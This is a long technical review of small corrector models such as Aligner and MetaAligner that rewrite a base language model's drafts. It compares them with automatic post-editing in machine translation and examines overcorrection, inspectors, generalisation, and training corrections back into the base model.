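An error can begin in the question. *Aligners*, which pairs several correctors with classifiers called inspectors, includes an example in its prompt for generating training data about factual accuracy. The question describes a man from Afghanistan and a man from England and asks which is a terrorist. The draft answer is the Afghan man. The answer given as correct is that the question doesn't contain enough information. A corrector has to reject the premise that one of the men must be a terrorist, because improving only the tone would leave the accusation in place. Aligner's fixed instruction doesn't include checking the question's assumptions, and the model has learned to copy the draft by default, so it is fairly likely to keep a false premise that is stated calmly.

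Other errors survive because the corrector doesn't know the right answer. *Aligners* offers a simple mathematical model of this. It treats what a language model produces as a sum,

output = content + θ₁ × style₁ + θ₂ × style₂ + …,

where each θ is the strength of one style, such as politeness. Content is hard to learn because it takes a great deal of memorised knowledge, and styles are easy. A corrector receives the content from the draft and only has to add the right style. The paper presents this as a reason why small correctors work. It also implies that they will leave factual errors alone, since those errors are in the content.

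The results fit that implication. The project trained separate correctors for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy from four small starting checkpoints, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the correction to the draft, as a range across the four checkpoints.

| Corrector's purpose | Falcon-40B drafts | Llama2-13B drafts | Llama2-70B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
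| Ethics | 61–73% | 64–73% | 63–76% |
| Helpfulness | 71–82% | 73–86% | 72–83% |
| Factual accuracy | 39–50% | 45–57% | 44–52% |

In eight of the 12 comparisons for factual accuracy, the correction won less than half the time. Only the correctors based on Phi-2, the strongest of the four checkpoints overall, passed 50% with all three base models, and their lead was slight. According to the paper, fixing hallucinations is still difficult and may take more powerful correctors.

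An example in the prompt about ethics shows that a correction can fix a draft's manner without supplying the knowledge it lacks. A user asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York, and the draft reply is an admission of ignorance, with swearing aimed at the user. The example correction politely recommends a navigation app, which removes the rudeness but still doesn't give the user a route.

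The corrector can also add errors, because it may make a mistake in any sentence it rewrites. When a user insulted the Black Lives Matter movement, Llama2-70B-Chat replied in part that the description was neither accurate nor respectful. Aligner-7B dropped the verb when it rephrased that sentence, writing that the description "not only inaccurate but also harmful". Some objectives can make errors more likely. Asking MetaAligner for professionalism means asking for more evidence, and if a post contains no further symptoms, the corrector might invent some.

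Training examples can also teach unnecessary changes. In one worked example on factual accuracy in *Aligners*, the draft answers a question about two men with "Unknown". The critique identifies no error, but the sample correction still replaces the answer with a full sentence. The change is harmless, but it teaches the model that generates the training data to rewrite answers it has just approved.

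### What machine translation found first

Researchers in automatic post-editing met the same problem when translation systems improved. In their annual competition, a shared task at the WMT machine translation conference, every team corrected the same drafts from a translation system it couldn't inspect. The official "do-nothing" baseline returned each draft unchanged. The main measure, TER, is the number of edits needed to turn a text into a human-corrected version, as a percentage of that version's length, so lower is better.

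In 2018 the organisers of the WMT shared task on automatic post-editing supplied drafts from an older phrase-based translation system, which assembles translations from stored fragments, and from a neural one. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reports the results alongside those of earlier years.

| Drafts | TER of the drafts | Drafts needing no change | Best reduction in TER |
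|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, English–German, phrase-based | 24.76 | Not given | 3.24 |
| 2017, English–German, phrase-based | 24.48 | About 15% | 4.88 |
| 2017, German–English, phrase-based | 15.55 | 45.0% | 0.26 |
| 2018, English–German, phrase-based | 24.24 | 15.0% | 6.24 |
| 2018, English–German, neural | 16.84 | 25.2% | 0.38 |

The best corrector of 2018 removed about a quarter of the necessary edits from the phrase-based drafts and only 2% from the neural ones. The German–English drafts of 2017 suggest that neural translation as such was not the obstacle. They came from a phrase-based system, but they were good, and the best corrector could hardly improve them either. (They also dealt with medicine instead of information technology, so the comparison is not exact.)

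Chatterjee and colleagues argue that good drafts make the task harder and call for conservative, precise systems that leave perfect sentences alone. When drafts are good, the corrector has fewer errors to learn from in training, and at test time it has fewer errors to fix and more perfect sentences to damage. TER exaggerates the damage, however, because the human-corrected version of a perfect draft is the draft itself, so replacing a word with an equally good synonym counts as a mistake.

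Teams had already tried to restrain their correctors. *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2016) describes the system that ranked first on the automatic measures that year. It combined several neural models and added features to control how faithful the output is to the input, because the paper considers neural models otherwise weak at this. In 2018 one team trained a single corrector on drafts from two kinds of system and marked each draft with the kind that produced it. A corrector with that information, which Aligner and MetaAligner do not receive, could learn to edit the better system's drafts less.

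The small gains on neural drafts may also have been due to a shortage of human corrections. The organisers supplied 28,000 human-corrected examples for the phrase-based system and fewer than 14,000 for the neural one, along with millions of artificial examples for each. Chollampatt and Tan (2020), in *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, suspected that correctors were failing for lack of real corrections. They collected a larger set of human corrections of English-to-German neural translations, and a corrector trained on it significantly improved the output of a strong neural system that was already adapted to the subject matter. A corrector can therefore improve good drafts, but it probably needs to be trained on many examples of their particular faults. Most of Aligner's training drafts came from models much weaker than GPT-4, which may be one reason it gained so little on GPT-4's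 factual answers.

### Deciding first whether to correct

In *Aligners*, the inspectors decide whether a draft needs correcting, and there is one for each of the three qualities. Each inspector is a BERT classifier, a small model that reads the question and the answer and returns a score from 0 to 1. The procedure runs like this:

1. All three inspectors score the draft.
2. The software puts the correctors in order, starting with the quality that has the lowest average score across the batch of answers.
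3. If the draft's score for that quality is below 0.5, the matching corrector revises it and the inspectors score the result again.
4. The software moves to the next quality and repeats the test, so an answer may go through no corrector or as many as three.

A modest inspector could help a great deal. If it flags a share s of the wrong drafts and a share q of the right ones, correction helps when

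f / h > [a / (1 − a)] × (q / s),

provided that the corrector does equally well on flagged and unflagged drafts. With s at 80% and q at 20%, the required ratio for a base model that is right 95% of the time falls from 19 to 4.75. The corrector in the earlier table would then repair about 12 answers in 1,000 and spoil about eight, instead of repairing 15 and spoiling 38. It would also run on only 23% of the drafts, which saves most of its running cost.

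There is only weak evidence that the project's inspectors leave good drafts alone. With Phi-2 correctors and Llama2-70B drafts, the single correctors won 76% of comparisons for ethics, 52% for factual accuracy and 83% for helpfulness. The full system, with inspectors and all three correctors, also won 83%. But it can apply several correctors to one answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much leaving good drafts alone helps. A better test would keep all three correctors and switch off only the inspectors.

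The 83% figure also implies that the inspectors changed at least 83% of the drafts, because the paper defines a win as a correction that scores higher than its draft, and an unchanged draft can't outscore itself. Changing so many may have been right, since the drafts came from versions of Llama2 and Falcon without chat training. The results tables include the chat versions only for comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence that the inspectors can recognise a good answer, which is what they would mostly have to do for a strong base model.

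Their training may make this difficult. Each inspector learns to score the draft in a training triple as 0 and the correction as 1. If the correction leaves a good draft unchanged, the same text appears once with each label, so the inspector's best possible score for it is 0.5, exactly the threshold for correcting. A developer could avoid this by removing such pairs or labelling both copies 1. The inspectors also learned from the same generated data as the correctors, so they may partly recognise the style of a correction instead of its quality.

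Adding inspectors didn't make up for the small size of the correctors on harmful questions. The project compared its system with the 7B Aligner of Ji and colleagues on part of BeaverTails, using the same base models. Its system lost all 12 comparisons, with win rates between 20% and 39%, but won nine of 12 on questions the project had generated itself. The 7B Aligner was larger and had trained on questions closer to BeaverTails, so these results are weak evidence about whether a separate inspector helps.

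Correctors can also work against each other. The project simulated two styles with artificial data and repeatedly applied the corrector for whichever style had the lower inspector score, stopping when both scores passed 0.9 or after five rounds. This took two corrections when the styles were independent and one when each improved the other. When the styles conflicted, the scores never both passed 0.9. With real answers, though, the scores for the other qualities usually rose as well after one correction.

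### Choosing between the draft and the correction

The software can instead run the corrector on every draft and use a scorer, such as a reward model or a ranker trained to compare two answers, to choose which text to return. A perfect scorer would keep every repair and reject every correction that made a right answer wrong, so accuracy would rise by (1 − a)f regardless of h. The GPT-3 experiment came close to this ideal by using an answer key in place of the scorer.

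An imperfect scorer must meet the same condition as an inspector, where s is now the share of repairs it accepts and q is the share of spoiled answers it accepts. Choosing after the correction means the scorer can evaluate exactly what the corrector changed, but it takes more compute because the corrector always runs. The inspectors in *Aligners* rate the text again after each correction, so they could also have served as scorers, but the published procedure never goes back to the draft when a score falls.

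Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much harm from bad corrections a scorer might prevent. In their tests, Aligner's corrections lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score by about two marks out of ten, while using a reward model to choose among four of the model's own answers raised it slightly. A reward model good enough for that should usually have scored the draft above a much worse correction. But scorers also make mistakes, and one that gives long or sympathetic answers higher marks would have accepted the corrections about the shelf and the dog.

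Where labelled test questions exist, the developer can decide for each task, instead of for each answer, whether to use the corrector. The 1.1B MetaAligner improved Llama2-13B-Chat's results on eight of the nine mental-health tasks, and the average gain over all nine, weighted equally, was 25.0 points. Turning the corrector off for the remaining task, where it lost 25 points, would have raised the average gain to 27.7. The developer should make this decision on one sample of questions and check it on another, because with nine tasks, some small losses will be due to chance.

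### Correcting against a source

Inspectors and scorers can prevent damage, but unlike a source, they don't give the corrector information it lacks. In post-editing, the original sentence is always available as a source, and it determines what the translation should mean. One team in the 2018 competition compared a corrector that read only the draft, one that read both the source and the draft, and a combination of the two. The combination worked best on both kinds of draft. Still, no team gained more than 0.38 TER on the neural drafts, so having the source doesn't by itself prevent overcorrection.

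An ordinary question doesn't contain its own answer, so the software would have to search for documents and add them to the corrector's prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest this for specialised subjects as future work. A relevant passage could increase f by supplying a missing fact and reduce h by confirming what the draft has right. An outdated or irrelevant passage could do the opposite, particularly if the corrector has learned to rely on whatever it is given.

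Aligner's results include a rough comparison between correcting a draft with its source text and correcting one without it. The prompt in DialogSum contains the conversation that the draft summarises, so the corrector can check the draft against it, whereas in TruthfulQA the corrector has to rely on what it learned in training.

| Corrector of GPT-4's drafts | Summaries, source in the prompt | TruthfulQA, no source |
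|---|---|---|
| Aligner-2B | +2.3% | −0.5% |
| Aligner-7B | +6.2% | −1.2% |
| Aligner-13B | +9.7% | −0.2% |

All three correctors improved the drafts of a much stronger model when the source was available, and larger correctors did better. Without the source, the size of the corrector made no clear difference. But the two tests measure different qualities, and the judge may have rewarded summaries for being clearer or more complete rather than more faithful to the conversation.

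## Do corrections carry over to new models, tasks and objectives?

A corrector saves the most when its owner can reuse it, but reuse also gives it text unlike its training data. A new base model changes the drafts, a new task such as programming changes the questions as well, and a new objective changes the sentence in the prompt that describes what to improve. A corrector may work well after one of these changes and badly after another.

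### New base models

Six of the 11 base models that Ji and colleagues tested had also written drafts for Aligner's training set: Alpaca-7B, the three Vicuna models and the two smaller Llama2-Chat models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat had not. The paper doesn't compare the two groups, but its scores for Aligner-7B give these average net win rates:

| Quality | Six familiar base models | Five new base models |
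|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 95.1% | 67.4% |
| Quality of summaries | 71.7% | 35.4% |
| Helpfulness on harmful questions | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| Harmlessness on harmful questions | 29.7% | 16.7% |
| Honesty | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Aligner clearly helps base models whose drafts it never trained on, although on three of the five qualities it helps them less than the models whose drafts it did train on. The helpfulness gains of the two groups are nearly equal only because of Claude 2, whose very short answers left a lot to add. Without Claude 2, the new base models gain only 10.3% in helpfulness.

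The new base models also differ from the familiar ones in strength, which seems to matter more than familiarity. On summaries, Beaver-7B gained 83.5% and Llama2-70B-Chat 70.1%, about as much as the familiar models, but GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained between 6% and 10%.

GPT-4's style was not entirely new to Aligner, because GPT-4 wrote more than half of the corrections in the training data, though none of the drafts. Ji and colleagues also found a cluster of GPT-4 refusals that scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which Aligner improved by adding information. Part of the gain on GPT-4 therefore came from fixing curt refusals, and a base model that refuses less curtly would gain less.

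MetaAligner's mental-health data allow a small test of whether a correction model helps more when it has trained on the base model's answers. Llama2-13B-Chat wrote a quarter of the training answers, and the 7B and 70B versions wrote none. MetaAligner-7B improved the 7B model's answers by an average of 32.6 points, the 13B model's by 29.8 and the 70B model's by 19.8, so training on the 13B model's answers gave that model no visible advantage.

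### Larger base models and larger correctors

Yang and colleagues report that gains mostly shrink as the base model grows and rise as the corrector grows. The Llama2-Chat family shows both trends on UltraFeedback, with gains measured in percentage points of win rate and averaged over the four objectives.

| Base model | MetaAligner-1.1B | MetaAligner-7B | MetaAligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +12.3 | +33.9 | +45.8 |
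| Llama2-13B-Chat | +11.5 | +33.1 | +45.8 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +13.1 | +26.6 | +37.2 |

MetaAligner-7B raises Llama2-70B-Chat's win rate against the reference answers by fewer points than Llama2-7B-Chat's, but it achieves about the same share of the possible gain on both. Llama2-7B-Chat's drafts beat the reference answers 15.9% of the time, so a perfect corrector could add 84.1 points, and MetaAligner-7B achieves 40% of that. Llama2-70B-Chat's drafts win 37.3% of the time, so a perfect corrector could add 62.7 points, and MetaAligner-7B achieves 42% of that. Yang and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on large base models as a sign that small correctors struggle with them, but stronger base models also have less room to improve on this measure.

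The final scores also suggest that the corrector makes good use of strong drafts. After correction by MetaAligner-7B, the 7B model's answers beat the reference 49.8% of the time, and the 70B model's answers beat it 63.9% of the time. If the corrector had ignored the drafts and written its own answers, the two scores would have been about the same.

Vicuna is an exception to the trend. On HH-RLHF, MetaAligner-7B's average gain rises from 21.9 points for Vicuna-7B to 25.3 for Vicuna-33B. However, Vicuna-33B is also an older version (1.3) than the two smaller Vicuna models (1.5).

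The size of the corrector matters most for the commercial models. On UltraFeedback, the average gain for Claude 3 Sonnet was 3.3 points with the 1.1B corrector, 21.0 with the 7B and 36.4 with the 13B. Moving a corrector to a much stronger base model may therefore require training a larger one. The share of the possible gain is also unlikely to stay near 40% indefinitely, because the break-even condition gets harder to meet as base models improve.

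### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar drafts

A corrector takes two inputs, the question and the base model's draft. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* argues that either can be unfamiliar to the corrector, because a user can ask an unusual question or a new base model can answer an ordinary question in an unusual way. The paper also argues that the module in its own method, RAM, should be less sensitive to a change of base model because it does not read a complete draft.

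The paper's evidence comes from correctors trained on preference pairs from HH-RLHF, where each draft was the answer that people had rejected. In testing, the drafts came from the base model, and many were presumably good. According to the paper, this mismatch hurt the correctors.

Its results cover a weaker and a stronger version of each base model. For instructions and summaries, the weaker version had brief fine-tuning and the stronger one full fine-tuning. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the weaker version had supervised fine-tuning and the stronger one DPO. The table shows how many points the length-controlled win rate rose or fell with Aligner, with GPT-4 as the judge. The correctors had 1 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B and 3 billion for Qwen2.5-14B.

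| Task | Llama, weaker | Llama, stronger | Qwen, weaker | Qwen, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | −5.2 | −5.8 | +0.3 | −8.2 |
| Summaries | −18.1 | −24.7 | −1.6 | −10.4 |
| Helpfulness | −8.1 | −12.7 | −1.1 | −14.5 |
| Harmlessness | −16.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 | −9.1 |

Aligner caused a larger loss for the stronger version than for the weaker one in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception, Llama on harmlessness, did not hold under a second judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, which measured a loss of 1.9 points for the weaker version and 8.0 for the stronger.

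This pattern fits the paper's argument, but it would also appear if every draft had resembled the training data, because better drafts contain more correct material that a corrector can get wrong. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need two base models that write equally good drafts, with drafts from only one of them in the training data.

Unfamiliar drafts probably can't explain the losses on instructions and summaries. For those tasks, the researchers built the training data from answers sampled from the weaker version of the base model. If they trained Aligner on the same samples, as seems likely, it had learned to correct that version's drafts. The Llama corrector still lowered the scores by 5.2 and 18.1 points.

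The corrector also seems to have used very little of the drafts. The two versions of Qwen scored 61.5% and 74.5% on helpfulness before correction, and 60.4% and 60.1% after it. A 3B model trained with DPO and answering on its own scored 62.8%. MetaAligner-7B did the opposite with Llama2-70B-Chat. A corrector trained only on preference pairs may never learn to keep a good answer, because the pairs give few examples of careful editing. Yang and colleagues also used preference pairs, but they first trained MetaAligner to copy answers.

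RAM's module, trained once on the preference data, improved both the supervised and the DPO versions of the two base models. For the DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised helpfulness from 68.0% to 72.2% and harmlessness from 73.1% to 79.9%. Unlike Aligner, RAM has a safeguard against weak modules, which may partly explain why its module carried over.

### Code, mathematics and general knowledge

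Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on four kinds of task that its training did not emphasise: programming (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH), instruction following (MT-Bench) and multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects (MMLU). The table shows the improvements with Aligner-7B for five of the 11 base models.

| Base model | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
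| GPT-4 | 1.89% | 0.72% | 0.11% | 5.00% |
| Claude 2 | 1.65% | 1.25% | 0.28% | 11.25% |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.67% | 2.32% | 9.44% | 17.50% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 2.52% | 1.24% | 12.83% | 15.00% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 2.68% | 0.91% | 2.36% | 7.50% |
| Average of all 11 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 14.4% |

All 88 published scores for Aligner-2B and Aligner-7B are positive, but many of the gains are small. GPT-4's 5% gain on MT-Bench's 80 questions means four more wins than losses. Its gain on MATH, if measured in percentage points, is about one problem in 900.

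The paper reports these figures as percentage increases but doesn't specify whether they are relative or in percentage points. The difference matters most for Llama2-7B-Chat's 12.83% on MATH. If the model had solved 5% of the problems before correction, a relative increase would raise its accuracy to 5.6%, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to 17.8%.

The relative increase is easier to believe. Aligner-7B started from Llama2-7B, a model of the same family and size as Llama2-7B-Chat, so it should have little mathematical knowledge that the base model lacks. In *Stream Aligner*, an 8B corrector trained specifically on MATH problems raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 11.3 points. Aligner-7B started from an older checkpoint and had no special training in mathematics, so it would be surprising if it had done better on a model of similar size.

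The HumanEval scores are also unclear. The benchmark has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 percentage points, but none of the published gains is a multiple of that. The gains may be averages over several runs or relative increases.

On MATH, the three commercial models gained less than 0.4%, while every open model gained more than 2%. This fits the idea that a corrector can only repair mistakes it has the knowledge to recognise. Aligner-2B did better than the larger Aligner-7B on MATH for four base models, including Llama2-70B-Chat (5.47% against 2.36%). Aligner-2B started from Gemma-2B, a newer checkpoint, which may be better at mathematics for its size.

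### Does the corrector copy when it is unsure?

Ji and colleagues give two reasons for these results. Aligner starts from checkpoints that already generalise well, and training on corrections teaches it the difference between good and bad answers. Aligner can also be conservative with unfamiliar material, copying the draft when that is better.

A copied draft keeps its original score, so copying can explain why Aligner did little harm but not why any scores rose. If Llama2-7B-Chat's gain in mathematics is real, Aligner must have corrected some wrong answers. GPT-4's near-zero gain on MATH could mean that Aligner often copied the draft, or that it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

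The training data only partly support copying a draft when the corrector is unsure whether it is correct. Aligner learned to copy drafts that already met the team's principles, so it learned to recognise good drafts. Recognising that it can't tell whether a proof is correct is a different skill, and the training triples have no label for it. Warm-up may still make the corrector copy by default when it sees nothing wrong with a draft. It would then leave correct solutions unchanged, along with solutions whose errors it missed.

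The frequency penalty that may have caused the rambling correction about the shelf would also make mathematics and code harder to copy, because they often repeat the same symbols. After eight equals signs, it would divide the odds of a ninth by about 15,000, so the corrector would copy the sign only if its probability was extremely high before the penalty. The team may have used different settings for these tests, but the paper doesn't mention any.

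The paper doesn't report how often Aligner copied drafts on any of the four tests, though this would be easy to measure. The team could count the drafts Aligner returned unchanged on each test, or use the Levenshtein ratio from their experiments on edit size. If the explanation is right, Aligner should change fewer words on MATH than on questions like those in its training data, and it should copy more of the drafts it would otherwise have made worse.

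*Stream Aligner* hints that corrections in mathematics involve a different process. In its corrector trained on mathematics, more layers seemed to take part in deciding whether to make a correction than in the original Aligner. The paper suggests that the main difficulty in mathematics is finding the error, and that fixing it is then fairly easy. The evidence is weak, because it comes from plots for a few answers. But if this is right, a corrector that has learned to recognise rudeness or danger has not learned the harder part of correcting a calculation.

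They appear to have tested their own corrector only on the three easy levels of MATH that it was trained on. They tested only two kinds of task, and they say that small correctors have trouble with very difficult, unfamiliar inputs.

### Six objectives that MetaAligner had not seen

Yang and colleagues tested new objectives by adding their descriptions to the corrector's prompt. They used 2,700 UltraFeedback questions, with Llama2-70B-Chat's answers as drafts. The prompt first listed the four objectives from the corrector's training, and they added six new ones, one at a time.

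| New objective | What the description asks for |
|---|---|
| Specific | Facts and details, no vague arguments |
| Factual | Correct facts, no invented statements |
| Readable | Easy to understand, not too technical |
| Fair | Different points of view, no one-sided arguments |
| Repeat | No repetition of the same point |
| Length | Concise, nothing redundant |

With MetaAligner-7B, adding the objective's description raised the win rate by 25.2 points for "Specific", 14.5 for "Factual" and 17.5 for "Readable". With all ten objectives in the prompt, the corrections beat the reference answers 48.5% of the time on average across the six new objectives, 14.3 points more than the drafts did. MetaAligner-13B reached 61.25%. The 1.1B corrector improved results on most of the new objectives only slightly, and the smaller correctors did badly on "Length".

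An objective's win rate rose when its description was added to the prompt and then stayed fairly stable. This is good evidence that the descriptions have an effect, because a corrector that made the same general improvements regardless of the prompt would not produce such a jump. However, Yang and colleagues report only one order of adding the objectives, so some of the jumps may depend on which objectives were already in the prompt.

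Adding an objective can also worsen results on the others. Adding "Fair" improved fairness but lowered the scores for "Readable" and "Factual" with both the 7B and the 13B corrector. This is plausible, since including several points of view makes an answer longer and more complicated, and giving both sides of a settled question can make it less accurate. Yang and colleagues say the number of objectives is in theory unlimited, but a user who adds one should check the others again.

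### How new are the new objectives?

"Factual" requires correct statements, but MetaAligner had already been trained on "Truthful", which requires the full truth, and "Honest", which rules out lies. A corrector could do well on "Factual" by treating it as another word for these. The description of "Specific" also mentions facts, and "Repeat" and "Length" both require cutting unnecessary text. The six descriptions therefore cover fewer than six new qualities. "Readable", "Fair", "Repeat" and "Length" are the better tests of generalisation.

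All six are also qualities most people would want in any answer. Training on UltraFeedback teaches the corrector to turn worse answers into better ones, and better answers may tend to be more specific and readable anyway. A harder test would use objectives that good answers don't usually meet, such as ending with a question or using only short words, or objectives that go against the training data, such as giving only one side of an argument for a debating exercise.

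Going from a 7B to a 13B corrector, with the same base model and dataset, raised the average win rate by 12.75 points on the new objectives and by 10.6 points on the trained ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on new objectives to the larger corrector's greater ability to interpret new descriptions from the prompt. But most of that gain could come from better correction in general, since the trained objectives improved almost as much.

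MetaAligner-7B still improved answers more on the objectives it was trained on. When it revised Llama2-70B-Chat's drafts, it gained 26.6 points on those objectives and 14.3 on new ones, though the two tests used different prompts and samples of questions. A developer who cares a lot about an objective has reason to include it in training instead of only describing it to the model.

GPT-4 judges the answers using the same description that the corrector receives. For "Length", this is that the answer "should be concise and avoid redundant content". This is a sensible test of whether the corrector follows the description, but not of whether the description expresses what the user wants. The judge may also accept an answer that only appears to have the desired quality. For example, the corrector could introduce a paragraph with "from another point of view" without adding a serious argument.

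Some of these objectives have more direct measures. Software can count words and repeated phrases, and people can check factual claims against sources. Giving a judge a differently worded description would also show whether the gains depend on the exact wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that six objectives are too few to show clearly how well MetaAligner generalises.

### Newer models, conversations and specialist fields

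Ji and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, *Stream Aligner* and the RAM paper all used base models from 2024 or earlier, not the frontier models of 2026. Ji and colleagues did use Llama3-70B-Instruct in their experiment on prompting the corrector, but they compared two sets of corrections with each other, so the result doesn't show whether Aligner improved the model's drafts. Chen and colleagues' corrector improved the answers of GPT-4o, also a 2024 model, on AlpacaEval.

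The four papers also leave out reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their answers would be hard for Aligner to correct. The steps may run to many thousands of tokens, well over Aligner's training limit of 2,048. If the corrector receives only the final answer, it may have no way to tell whether the reasoning behind it was careful. It would also have trained mostly on drafts from models that made much simpler mistakes.

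The evidence on conversations is mixed. MetaAligner's HH-RLHF corrector reads the earlier turns along with the draft, and it improved the answers of all ten base models on average. The RAM paper's Aligners also trained on HH-RLHF conversations, but they made the answers worse. Developers also have to choose whether to keep the draft or the correction in the conversation history. If they keep the correction, the base model has to continue from words it did not write, and if they keep the draft, it may refer to something the user never saw.

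Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report tests on images or a comparison across languages. The main specialist field that either team studied is mental health. Yang and colleagues trained separate correctors for it and tested them on the same nine tasks, so the result does not show transfer. They do not report how the general UltraFeedback corrector performs on those tasks. A clinic would need that comparison to decide whether to use a general corrector or collect its own ratings.

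## Can the corrections be trained back into the base model?

A developer who can change the base model's weights doesn't have to keep the corrector. It can produce training data instead:

1. The base model writes a draft for each of a large set of questions.
2. The corrector revises every draft.
3. The developer trains the base model on the results. SFT uses the corrections as target answers. RLHF and DPO use each correction and its draft as a preference pair, with the correction as the better answer.

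The trained model then answers alone, so users no longer wait for a second model. But the developer has to repeat the training for each new base model, and someone using MetaAligner could no longer choose different objectives for each answer.

SFT on the corrections could in principle make the corrector redundant. The corrections are samples from the combined system described earlier, so a base model that learned perfectly from enough of them would give the same answers, with the same probabilities, from the question alone. This works only if the base model wrote the drafts. If another model wrote them, the base model would learn to imitate that model combined with the corrector, and its own knowledge would have no influence on the answers it imitates.

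### Learning from a weaker model

The corrector is usually smaller than the base model, so it may seem odd to use it as a teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a similar arrangement as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

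(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels but 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for training reward models.

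Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already knows a good deal about the task, so the weak model's labels only need to bring that knowledge out. But the strong model may also learn to imitate the weak model's errors.

In their experiments, the weak model labels each example without help. Ji and colleagues argue on their project page that a corrector should give better labels because it starts from the strong model's answer. For example, a 70B model might correctly explain how two medicines interact but add a rude remark. A 7B corrector can delete the remark and copy the explanation, even if it could not have written the explanation itself.

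The advantage disappears when the error is in the explanation and the corrector doesn't detect it. The label then contains the base model's mistake, and SFT makes that mistake more likely. A corrector can also turn a right answer into a wrong label, and if most drafts are right, the labels can end up less accurate than the drafts.

### What happened when Ji and colleagues tried it

Ji and colleagues trained three models on corrections and compared each with its original version on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. Aligner-7B supplied the corrections for the first two models and Aligner-13B for the third. The table shows net win rates averaged over the two question sets.

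| Base model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

SFT improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three models. The Alpaca models had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training, which makes the large gains in harmlessness less impressive. Ji and colleagues also point out that a model can become safer simply by refusing to answer. For Alpaca2-70B, helpfulness rose by 9.3% and 7.2% on the two question sets, and each gain was close to what chance could produce.

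In the RLHF row for Alpaca2-13B, the BeaverTails results for helpfulness and harmlessness appear to be swapped. The paper gives +46.0% for helpfulness and +20.2% for harmlessness, and an early version lists 27 losses for helpfulness and 246 for harmlessness. In all the other comparisons behind this table, the trained model has at least 180 losses on helpfulness and at most 82 on harmlessness. Swapping the two results back would make the averages +8.7% for helpfulness and +56.8% for harmlessness, so RLHF would still be ahead of DPO on helpfulness but well behind SFT.

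### Whose drafts were they?

The main text of the paper describes correcting the strong model's own answers, but according to a footnote to the results, Alpaca-7B wrote all the draft answers. If the footnote is right, only the Alpaca-7B results test the method as described. The 13B and 70B models would have been trained on corrected answers from a smaller model, which is closer to the experiment of Burns and colleagues. The labels would then have contained none of the larger models' own knowledge.

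According to the same footnote, the questions came from Aligner's own training set, so the corrector had already seen corrections by GPT-4 and people for them and might have done worse on new questions. Burns and colleagues avoided this by having the weak model label examples it had not trained on. According to the project page, Aligner corrected a new dataset, which contradicts the footnote. The footnote may also be wrong to name Aligner-7B as the only corrector.

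The early version of the paper has some evidence on this point. It also compares the SFT models with the untrained models plus a corrector, which are the two options a developer would choose between. Each cell gives helpfulness first, then harmlessness.

| Comparison | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca2-13B | Alpaca2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected drafts against plain drafts | +6.2% / +64.6% | +39.8% / +59.8% | +38.3% / +58.6% |
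| Trained model against corrected drafts | −15.1% / +5.4% | −10.4% / +4.1% | −53.1% / +8.9% |
| Trained model with corrector against trained model alone | +2.4% / +6.0% | +2.2% / +7.4% | +8.9% / +3.4% |

Training the corrections into the model made its answers slightly more harmless than running the corrector, but less helpful. The loss was severe for Alpaca2-70B, whose answers the judge found less helpful than the corrected drafts in 71% of comparisons. A 70B model trained on its own corrected drafts should have come much closer to them, so this result fits the footnote's account that the drafts came from a weaker model. The smaller gap for Alpaca2-13B fits that account less well, because that model too would have learned from a weaker model's drafts. Alpaca-7B also lost some helpfulness even though it learned from its own corrected drafts, so some of the loss probably comes from the training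 itself.

Nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered without a version of each model trained on the original human and GPT-4 corrections. The published results show improvement over an untrained model, but not how much performance was lost by using a weak teacher.

### Why did RLHF and DPO reduce helpfulness?

Ji and colleagues say RLHF and DPO made the models cautious, so their answers contained less information. They suggest that training a reward model and then optimising against it loses more information than learning directly from the corrections. This loss can't explain the DPO results, since DPO has no separate reward model and did worse than RLHF on helpfulness.

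Greater caution is a plausible explanation, because a judge told to disregard safety should mark down a bare refusal. But a model that had only become more cautious would rarely give more harmful answers than before. Alpaca-7B lost 148 of about 1,400 harmlessness comparisons with the original model after DPO, but only 36 after SFT. Something else seems to have gone wrong, and counting refusals and reading a sample of the answers would help to find out what.

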